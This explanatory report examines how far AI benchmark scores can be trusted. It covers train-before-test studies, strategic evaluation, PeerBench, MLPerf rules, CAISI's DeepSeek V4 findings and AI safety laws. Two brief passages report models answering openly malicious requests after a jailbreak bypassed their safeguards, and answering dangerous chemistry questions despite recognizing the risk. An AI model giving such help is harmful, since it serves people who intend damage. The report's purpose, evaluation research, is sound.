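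Two further experiments support this explanation. When the team gave extra practice to only some of the older models, those models pulled ahead of the other older ones by about as much as the newer models had, and the gap disappeared once all of them had practiced. The second experiment used two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, which in their usual form don't show the model a list of options. The tester checks which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this form, but they had a large one when the team rewrote the same questions as multiple-choice items with options A to D. Practice with the multiple-choice format would produce this pattern, while memorized answers would not.

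The adjustment also made abilities appear less suddenly. Before practice, the older models started to beat random guessing on MMLU at about 10²² computing operations. After 64,000 practice questions, they needed only about a sixteenth of that. The metric had not changed, and switching to a smoother one had not removed the jump on MMLU, so Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of sudden abilities by the choice of metric is incomplete.

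These results are compatible with progress in AI. The comparison holds computing power constant, but companies kept using more computing power, and scores kept rising as they did, even after models had equal practice. Newer models were also often smaller and cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters and took about as much computing to train. Customers also benefit from a model that can already follow a format, whatever the reason.

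The method requires access to a model's weights, or at least permission to train it, so outsiders can't apply it to most leading commercial models. It also needs a lot of suitable practice data, which may not exist for long office projects or research mathematics. If a company has trained on private data that evaluators can't obtain, the comparison may still be unfair after the adjustment.

Later work supports the general idea. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, gave 61 models the same practice for each of 24 benchmarks, training a separate version of each model for each benchmark. Average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's *τ* (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means two benchmarks agreed about which of two models was better about 76% of the time before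 the practice and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

Two of the three researchers also worked on the earlier paper, so this is not an independent confirmation. They also left out six benchmarks where training had behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve many of the models, which may have made the method look more reliable than it is. The method has worked in experiments on small and medium-sized open models, with up to 14 billion parameters in this study. The study did not remeasure how far newer models lead older ones, so the estimate that the method removes most of that lead still comes from the 2024 paper.

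### Rankings that outlast scores

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Ladder and both training studies, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning," according to Quanta Magazine. He thinks they have helped the field despite their flaws because a ranking can be right even when the scores are wrong.

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, takes its main evidence from image recognition. A system's accuracy often changes when researchers test it on new images, even very similar ones, but the order of the systems usually stays the same. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they trained the main systems of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the systems ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet. The better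 systems were better in general, even though years of competition on one test had made their exact scores unreliable.

Hardt's argument is weaker for language models. Everyone in the ImageNet contest trained on the same images, while AI companies choose their own training data and mostly keep it secret. Zhang and colleagues found low agreement before models had equal practice, which shows how much differences in training matter. The argument therefore supports rankings of models with similar preparation, but not the rankings in a typical release announcement.

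As Zhu's price estimates showed, a stable ranking also doesn't help much in judging how fast AI is improving. If an error raises every new model's score by 10 points, someone choosing among those models can ignore it, but a forecaster or regulator can't.

### Keeping developers uncertain

A test can push companies to neglect whatever it leaves out, even if none of its questions have leaked. *Strategic Evaluation*, a paper by Truong, Wang and colleagues for the NeurIPS 2026 conference, models this as a game between an evaluator, who wants a model that is good at everything society needs, and a developer, who wants the highest published score. Each knows about only some of the abilities that matter, and the developer may know about more of them than the evaluator.

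Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, announced set of tests can guarantee the best result for society when the evaluator doesn't know every important task. Suppose people need a model for programming, mathematics and Swahili, but the evaluator can test only the first two. If the evaluator announces this, the developer has no reason to work on Swahili.

Under one proposal, the evaluator keeps its tests secret and picks one at random. A developer that thinks its model might be tested on Swahili will train for it, even if the evaluator has no Swahili test. This approach depends partly on developers overestimating what the evaluator can measure.

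The model falls short of the best possible one by at most

4 × *B* × *d*,

where *B* is the largest difference that the choice of model can make to a score on any task, and *d* is the distance between what the developer expects on the test and what society needs. *d* runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap. The guarantee is weak unless the match is very close. If scores run from 0 to 100 and *d* is 0.1, the model could still be up to 40 points worse than the best possible. At 0.25 or above, the formula guarantees nothing. The actual loss could be much smaller, but the theorem does not show that it would be.

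A single random task also gives a very noisy score. If a model's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, its published score will too. Averaging 25 random tasks from a large pool reduces this to about 4 points. But each published task shows the developer what the evaluator tends to test, and after enough rounds the developer will notice what is never tested, such as Swahili.

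The evaluator can slow this down by publishing fewer tasks, but a lasting solution requires new kinds of test. Truong and colleagues suggest finding gaps through user complaints and regular reviews. If the evaluator fills gaps quickly enough, it can publish more tasks. Filling gaps requires more than replacing old questions with new ones of the same kind.

The researchers simulated the game with data from 48 AI models' answers to MMLU-Pro. They reduced the questions to eight skills and let the evaluator see only four. Without new kinds of test, the gap between the developer's choices and what society needed grew as the rounds went on. With new kinds of test, the gap grew at first and then shrank. The worst results came from publishing many tasks while updating slowly, which the researchers say is how many benchmarks operate.

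In the model, developers care only about the published score. Real companies also want customers to return, which gives them some reason to work on abilities that no benchmark covers. Their training would therefore probably be less narrow than the model predicts. It is also hard to measure what developers expect to be tested on. Secret tests are common, but the full mechanism, with its random draws and continual search for gaps, exists only in theory and simulation.

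### The cost of good questions

Evaluators can only fill gaps if someone pays for the new tests. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, a working paper in economics, model why the market may supply too few good ones. They treat a published score as

score = true quality + bias + noise / validity.

Bias includes contamination and training aimed at the test. Validity is how well the benchmark distinguishes the best models, so if it falls by half, the noise doubles.

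A question adds most to a benchmark's validity when it is about as hard as the best models can manage and developers haven't had a chance to prepare for it. As models improve, the benchmark therefore depends increasingly on its hardest questions, which only a few experts can write. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty, so keeping a benchmark useful becomes steadily more expensive.

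A good benchmark benefits customers, investors, governments and rival developers, but its producer earns only part of that value. If the producer captures a fifth of it, it will stop spending when another dollar would still bring society five dollars in benefits. This underspending follows from standard economics, but its size depends on figures that nobody has measured well. AI could lower the cost of writing and checking hard questions. Epoch AI used it to find the errors in FrontierMath.

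An AI company can gain more from a benchmark than an ordinary producer, because a good result helps it sell its models. Esposito and Zhang argue that whoever controls a benchmark gains power over the public account of AI progress, which gives companies a reason to influence the benchmark's contents. This part of their argument is less formal, because none of their model's four main results involves a company choosing the questions. A company could try to increase the equation's bias in its own favor, for instance by paying for questions in a field where its models are strong.

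Companies do not necessarily act on this incentive. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but its models did not do significantly better on the problems the company had seen than on those it had not.

To limit such influence while keeping questions useful, Esposito and Zhang recommend that benchmark operators keep current questions secret but publish how they write, select and grade them. In their view, disclosing the questions makes a test less valid, while disclosing these procedures makes it more valid.

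### Exams with supervision

Wohnig and colleagues combine many of these ideas in PeerBench, a design for testing AI models much as universities test applicants. Their position paper criticizes a system in which companies can test their models privately, as often as they like, and announce the result they prefer.

In PeerBench, reviewers called validators write the questions and check one another's work. Before a test, they publish a digital fingerprint of each question and answer, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. Every model then takes the test in the same sealed computing environment, which keeps a signed record of everything that goes in and out. Afterward, the validators reveal a random sample of the questions so that others can check them against the fingerprints for changes.

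Each round replaces a fixed share of the questions. Retired questions can be published for research but no longer count toward new scores. Validators gain or lose reputation based on the quality of their work, and questions from validators with good reputations count for more. Any team can enter if it pays for the computing.

This would prevent several practices seen in earlier cases. A company could not choose a favorable harness or quietly rerun the test until its score improved. It also could not announce only its best subject, because PeerBench would publish scores for every area. The fingerprints guard against evaluators changing questions after seeing the results.

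They do not prove that the questions were good or that no validator gave them to a friend at an AI company before the test. The reputation system is supposed to discourage this, but validators could conspire to raise one another's reputations. PeerBench would also need a large number of new questions and a way to compare scores from different rounds.

Leading companies might refuse to put their models in a sealed environment that someone else controls, since anyone with the weights could copy the model. If PeerBench instead connected to the companies' own servers, the companies would receive the questions and could change the model's settings without anyone noticing. Using each set of questions only once would limit the damage from leaks, but the test still would not be fully supervised.

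PeerBench has a working prototype online, which Wohnig and colleagues describe as a minimal version. They offer the full design as an addition to open benchmarks and call for more research on its incentives, governance and reliability.

### An audit trail for every score

Ganhotra has a simpler proposal that would leave existing tests in place: "no leaderboard without an audit trail." He wants each published score to come with a record of

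- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed;
- any details the tests require but the instructions leave out;
- what the operator did to prevent leaks;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on a cleaner part of the test, if there is one.

With such a record, a reader would have known that some SWE-bench tasks required a function name the model was never given. The second score would also show whether a company's lead depended on faulty tasks.

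Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on its internal "Expert-SWE" test, up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no results for other companies' models and did not explain how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, also led an announcement with its own "CursorBench."

An audit trail makes some kinds of gaming easier to detect, provided that its author was honest and someone reads it, but it doesn't prevent gaming. A company could write a flattering record of its own internal test, and outsiders couldn't check it without seeing the tasks. Reviewing a benchmark is also expensive. OpenAI needed five engineers for each flagged task in its review of SWE-Bench Pro. Publishing a detailed list of hidden requirements could also help developers train for them, so operators might have to withhold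 the list until they retire the tasks.

Parts of the proposal are already in use. Terminal-Bench's maintainers revise their tasks in public, and Anthropic has recalculated its SWE-bench scores without the problems its models seemed to have memorized. But no general rule requires leaderboards to publish such a record. In an article accepted for publication in *Communications of the ACM*, Ganhotra asks the industry to adopt one voluntarily.

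## Outside evaluators, standards and laws

Ganhotra's audit trail would be voluntary, but makers of AI chips and servers already follow stricter rules when they publish test results. They compare their products on MLPerf, a set of speed tests that began in 2018. MLCommons, the consortium that runs MLPerf, has more than 125 members and affiliates, including rivals such as Nvidia and Intel.

Any system of outside control must decide who selects the tests, who runs them, who pays, who may publish the results and what happens after a bad result. In MLPerf, the members agree on the tests, each company runs them at its own expense, and competitors check the results before MLCommons publishes them. A company with a slow system risks only its reputation, but one that breaks the rules can be barred from taking part.

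### How MLPerf controls its members

*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019) describes two divisions in MLPerf's tests for running trained models. In the closed division, companies must use the same AI models, data and quality targets. An image classifier with a reference accuracy of 76.46%, for example, must still reach 75.70%, so companies can't gain much speed by sacrificing accuracy. In the open division, companies may change the model and the quality target but must document what they changed.

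MLPerf's closed division bans some techniques that are common in commercial services. Translation services store their answers to common requests such as "I love you," but MLPerf forbids this because a large system could store the whole test. It also forbids any optimization that exploits the test's fixed sequence of requests.

Other rules address common problems in AI companies' announcements. In the test that imitates a busy server, a company must make five runs and report the lowest result, whereas OpenAI announced the best of Astra's six ARC-AGI-3 scores. Each entry also carries a label showing whether customers can already get the system. A similar rule would have required Meta to label its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick.

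Companies upload their code, system descriptions and logs for review before MLCommons releases the results. *MLPerf HPC* (2021) reports that in the supercomputer edition, they may also use one another's training settings during the review and rerun their own systems. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to find mistakes, and a company gains less from clever tuning if others can copy it.

MLCommons also controls how companies advertise their results, because it owns the MLPerf trademark. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that skips the review to print "unverified" next to each score. Anyone who compares two results must use the main text, table or figure to state any difference in version or division. The launch reports comparing GPT-6 Astra's adapter score with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score would have broken such a rule.

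A company has three business days to take down material that violates the guidelines. MLCommons can then demand a public correction, bar the company from future rounds or permanently mark its results as non-compliant.

MLPerf's rules control how members run and describe the tests more than which tests they choose. A company can enter only the tests that suit its product, while the older processor benchmark SPEC CPU requires results for every component. Members also have a role in enforcement, because the working group responsible for the benchmark votes if MLCommons' officials and the company can't agree. MLCommons can choose whether to announce a violation, so outsiders can't tell how often members have broken the rules.

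AI developers could copy much of this, including the review of harnesses and the rules on advertising. But MLPerf's task is easier because it holds the AI model fixed and measures the machine. A language model benchmark has to measure the model itself, and reviewers can't inspect the training data for leaked questions.

The *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish unofficial results from AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark. This stops companies from advertising flattering private runs, but also stops critics from publishing unflattering ones.

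### Government institutes and their guidance

The US and British governments each have an institute that tests AI models. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In September 2026, the president made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though it published most of its work as CAISI.

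In January 2026 CAISI released draft guidance on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it covers choosing benchmarks to fit a stated purpose, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. It is for technical staff at AI developers, companies that use AI and external evaluators. The guidance is voluntary, so whoever runs a test still chooses it, pays for it and decides whether to publish the results.

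Customers could give it more force by asking suppliers to follow it. The US government is a large customer, and NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support the evaluation of AI systems during federal procurement.

Britain's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a free program for running evaluations. CAISI has used Inspect's standard agent in its own tests, so the two institutes partly share a harness. Both belong to NAAIMES, an international network of ten members that also includes the European Union, Japan and Kenya. AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance in July. The guidance (NAAIMES, 2026) doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the results. It also excludes tests of agents, for which it refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and METR, among others. Governments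 have therefore agreed mainly on the less contested parts of testing, since most of the disputes over SWE-bench and ARC-AGI-3 concerned the design of the tests, the setup for agents or the meaning of the scores.

### What CAISI found about DeepSeek V4

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI concluded that it was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

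| Test, as run by CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench (translating programs into another language) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
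| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private puzzles | 46% | 63% | −17 |

On average, V4 was slightly ahead of Opus 4.6 on the first six tests but 16 points behind on the last three, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so V4's poor results on those three did not affect the decision to include them.

DeepSeek's table made V4 look about six months more advanced than CAISI's evaluation did, but there is no sign that DeepSeek inflated its scores. CAISI reproduced the company's result on GPQA Diamond, and DeepSeek didn't hide its weak results on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private.

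It is less clear why V4 did so much worse on these three tests. DeepSeek may have trained it on material similar to the public tests. That could explain why V4 trailed by 16 points on PortBench, a private programming test, but by only 5 on SWE-bench Verified, a public one. But Verified was nearly saturated and had many faulty tasks, which may have hidden a larger difference. V4 may also be worse at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles, which the science and mathematics tests hardly measure.

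CAISI's estimate also depends on its weights. CAISI weighted five fields equally, so the only hacking test and the only puzzle test each counted for a fifth, while three mathematics tests shared a fifth. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 4.8 points in a plain average of the nine tests, and by 7.7 points with CAISI's weights.

CAISI did not average percentages in this way, so these figures only show the direction of the effect. It estimated each model's ability *θ* and each question's difficulty *δ* from

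P(correct) = σ(*θ* − *δ*),

a simpler version of the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which every question has the same slope. It then converted abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 scored 800. On a question that Opus 4.6 has an even chance of solving, V4 would therefore have about a 25% chance. The margins of error were under 30 points for each model, but they don't account for the choice of fields.

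### Whose models a government tests

As a government body, CAISI has political reasons to look closely at Chinese models. NIST (2026) lists among the center's tasks publishing evaluations of Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship." Since 2025, every evaluation of a named model on NIST's list of the center's publications has been of a Chinese model. In 2024, under its old name, the center published pre-release tests of American models that it had run jointly with the British institute.

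An evaluator's choice of subject can determine which models look bad. In an evaluation of earlier DeepSeek models, NIST (2025) reported that they repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. That finding is useful, but American models are unlikely to do badly on a test of Chinese propaganda. The same evaluation found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This second test applies equally to any country's models, so it is better evidence of a difference in quality.

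The US government has told the public less about its tests of American models. In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing the models' hacking abilities, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that it had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date. Secrecy may be sensible for hacking tests, but it makes an American company's claims harder for readers to compare with an official result than a Chinese company's.

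None of this shows that CAISI's measurements are wrong. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had tested and found it cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, a comparable American model, on five of seven tests. It also reports that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2, until then the strongest downloadable model at hacking. The British institute took part in that evaluation. Although Britain is a close American ally, the involvement of a second institute makes a careless or slanted result less likely.

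China has its own official tester, CAICT, a state research institute. In July 2025 it assessed 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu and rated nine medium risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT mostly publishes its results without naming the models. Customers therefore usually can't tell from the results which products to avoid.

### What the law requires

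Safety rules for the most advanced AI models in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois mostly govern procedures and disclosure. No law in these jurisdictions specifies which benchmarks AI companies must put in a release announcement.

| Rules | Who chooses the safety tests | Role of outsiders | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer, within quality standards | External evaluators, with exceptions | Voluntary, but a way to comply with binding duties |
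| California's SB 53 | The developer | The developer must disclose how far it used them | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer | No annual audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | Annual independent audits from 2028 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

The European rules come closest to governing the choice of tests. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardized, up-to-date methods. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that companies can use to show that they comply. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must examine: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The chapter also sets standards for how hard evaluators must try to bring out a model's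 abilities, but it does not list required benchmarks.

Signatories must also let independent evaluators test the model, unless it resembles one they have already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They send full reports to the EU's AI Office, but the public may see only a summary. The AI Office can test a model itself if a company doesn't provide enough information. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

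The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must ensure that these systems reach an appropriate level of accuracy and state which metrics they used, but the Act does not prescribe the metrics. Branford and Kraft describe a stricter requirement, writing that companies must benchmark the systems' accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

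The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework describing how they test for and address catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must summarize the test results and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a company breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

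An inflated coding score would not fall under that ban, although general laws against deceptive advertising and securities fraud might cover it. A bad score on a safety test isn't a violation either, and it has consequences only if the framework the company wrote for itself includes them.

New York's law is similar. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

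Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as a first for a state. An audit could catch a company that skipped a promised test or misreported its result. But if auditors only check whether the company followed its own framework, they can't object that it chose an easy test. The audits won't start until 2028, so no one knows yet how strict they will be.

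### When a company prefers a low score

A company wants a high score on a coding test, but it may prefer a low one on a test of whether its model can help build a weapon. A high score on the weapons test could oblige the company to add safeguards, delay the release or explain itself to regulators. In the EU, it could also contribute to the model being classed as a systemic risk, which brings extra duties.

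Evaluators can easily produce a low score by using a poor prompt, withholding tools, counting every refusal as a failure or allowing too few attempts. In a hypothetical example, a company promises stronger safeguards if its model solves half the tasks in a hacking test, and the model has a 20% chance of solving each task per attempt. With one attempt per task, it scores 20% on average, and the company doesn't have to do anything more. If the test allows five independent attempts, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds, the average score is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, and the company must add the safeguards.

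Leaving out the methods that inflate ordinary scores can therefore make a model score too low on a safety test. A gap between harnesses as wide as Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 could move a model across almost any threshold. A realistic safety test should use the harness and the number of attempts that a determined attacker would use. The EU code requires evaluators to minimize the risk of underestimating the model.

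Companies sometimes want their models to score high on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI included a test of exploiting software flaws in its announcement of Astra and presented the higher score as progress. Hacking skill helps customers find flaws in their own systems, and a company can advertise it as a sign of general ability. The pressure toward a low score should be strongest where a high score triggers costs and doesn't impress customers, as with biological weapons.

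The incentive reverses again for tests of good behavior, such as avoiding falsehoods or prejudice, because a high score makes the company look responsible. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether higher scores on such tests reflect safety work. They ran dozens of models on ordinary capability benchmarks and summarized each model's results as a single number, its score on the component that explained most of the variation. They measured how closely each safety benchmark's scores followed that number.

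Many safety benchmarks correlated closely with models' general capabilities, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could therefore raise its "safety" score just by training a larger model, and present ordinary progress as progress in safety. Researchers call this safetywashing. On tests of dangerous knowledge, more capable models scored as less safe because they knew more that could do harm.

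A safety test that correlates strongly with general ability can still be useful. A model that knows more may mislead fewer people, and users benefit whatever the cause. But the correlation makes it harder to tell whether a company's safety research is working. To show that it is, the company's model would have to score better on the test than other models of similar general ability.

Some people who build safety benchmarks also have doubts about them. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026. One, with more than ten years in industry, said that a bad score has no clear consequences and that companies often publicize safety benchmarks as part of a "PR campaign." Another feared that the tests give developers a false sense of safety. The participants in industry said their companies relied instead on internal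 methods, such as deliberate attacks on the model, user logs and feedback.

Part of the difficulty is defining harm. A participant who had built a mental health benchmark said that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, despite training sessions and several rounds of rating. If experts disagree, a company can legitimately choose a benchmark whose definition of harm suits its model.

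Five interviews are too few to show how common these views are, and Li and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own contacts. The participants worked on subjects such as bias, toxicity and well-being, so their remark that bad scores have no consequences may not hold for tests of hacking or weapons, where some companies have tied safeguards to the results.

### Official tests can date, leak or be captured

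A government that chose the tests itself would have to keep replacing them. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4, its suite was already becoming outdated. GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100% on four of the nine tests, so those four were close to saturation. The suite also included SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had abandoned two months earlier. CAISI's own PortBench and the hacking test still separated the models well, which suggests that an official body can keep its suite useful if it writes new tests.

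Independent researchers often have less reason to update their benchmarks. Four of the five developers in Li's study had not done so since publication and had no plans to. They cited a lack of time, money and incentives, and one had never learned whether anyone was using his test. The fifth updated his benchmark regularly and estimated an "expiration date" for each dataset he published.

Lawmakers don't name any tests, so their laws don't become obsolete when a benchmark saturates. But this leaves the choice of tests to developers. The EU code specifies which risks to test for and how good the tests must be, but not the questions. This is a reasonable compromise, provided that the AI Office is willing to reject a weak test.

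Guidance on methods also stays useful longer than a set of questions. In November 2026 the American center published a second draft, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened it for comment until February 2027. Uplift is how much more people can do with a model's help than without it, and it will remain relevant however capable models become.

Official evaluators also depend on the industry for expertise, which gives companies a chance to influence them. In October 2026 Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the American center. It has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% correctly. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that models usually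 answered even when they recognized that a question could be dangerous.

According to Scale, the government chose the subject and will decide what to do about the results. But Scale's head of policy said the company could build such tests "over and over again" for other fields, so it has a commercial interest in persuading officials that they need more of them. Meta, one of the developers such tests assess, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025. Neither fact shows that DualChem is biased, but an agency could reduce the risk of bias by having a second contractor or its own staff check the questions and rerun the models, as Epoch AI did with o3 after OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath.

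MLPerf gives companies even more influence, since they write the rules and vote on disputes. It probably works because the members have opposing interests, so each wants to stop the others from cheating. They have less reason to object to a rule that makes them all look good, such as one that lets them skip unfavorable tests.

Private tests can leak even when a government owns them. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on computers under its own control, so the questions never reached DeepSeek. It can't normally do that with American models whose weights are secret, so their developers receive the questions, as they do in ARC Prize's tests. Repeated use of PortBench could therefore favor the American models that CAISI compares with Chinese ones.

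In July 2026, NIST (2026) described a safer arrangement, a new program called AITE in which developers volunteer their models and the agency runs them on hidden data in a sealed environment. All participants get the same data, metrics and scoring. In the first phase, however, NIST will accept only "a very limited number" of outside models and tests. The leading companies might also be as reluctant to hand over their models as they would be with PeerBench, and no law requires them to take part.
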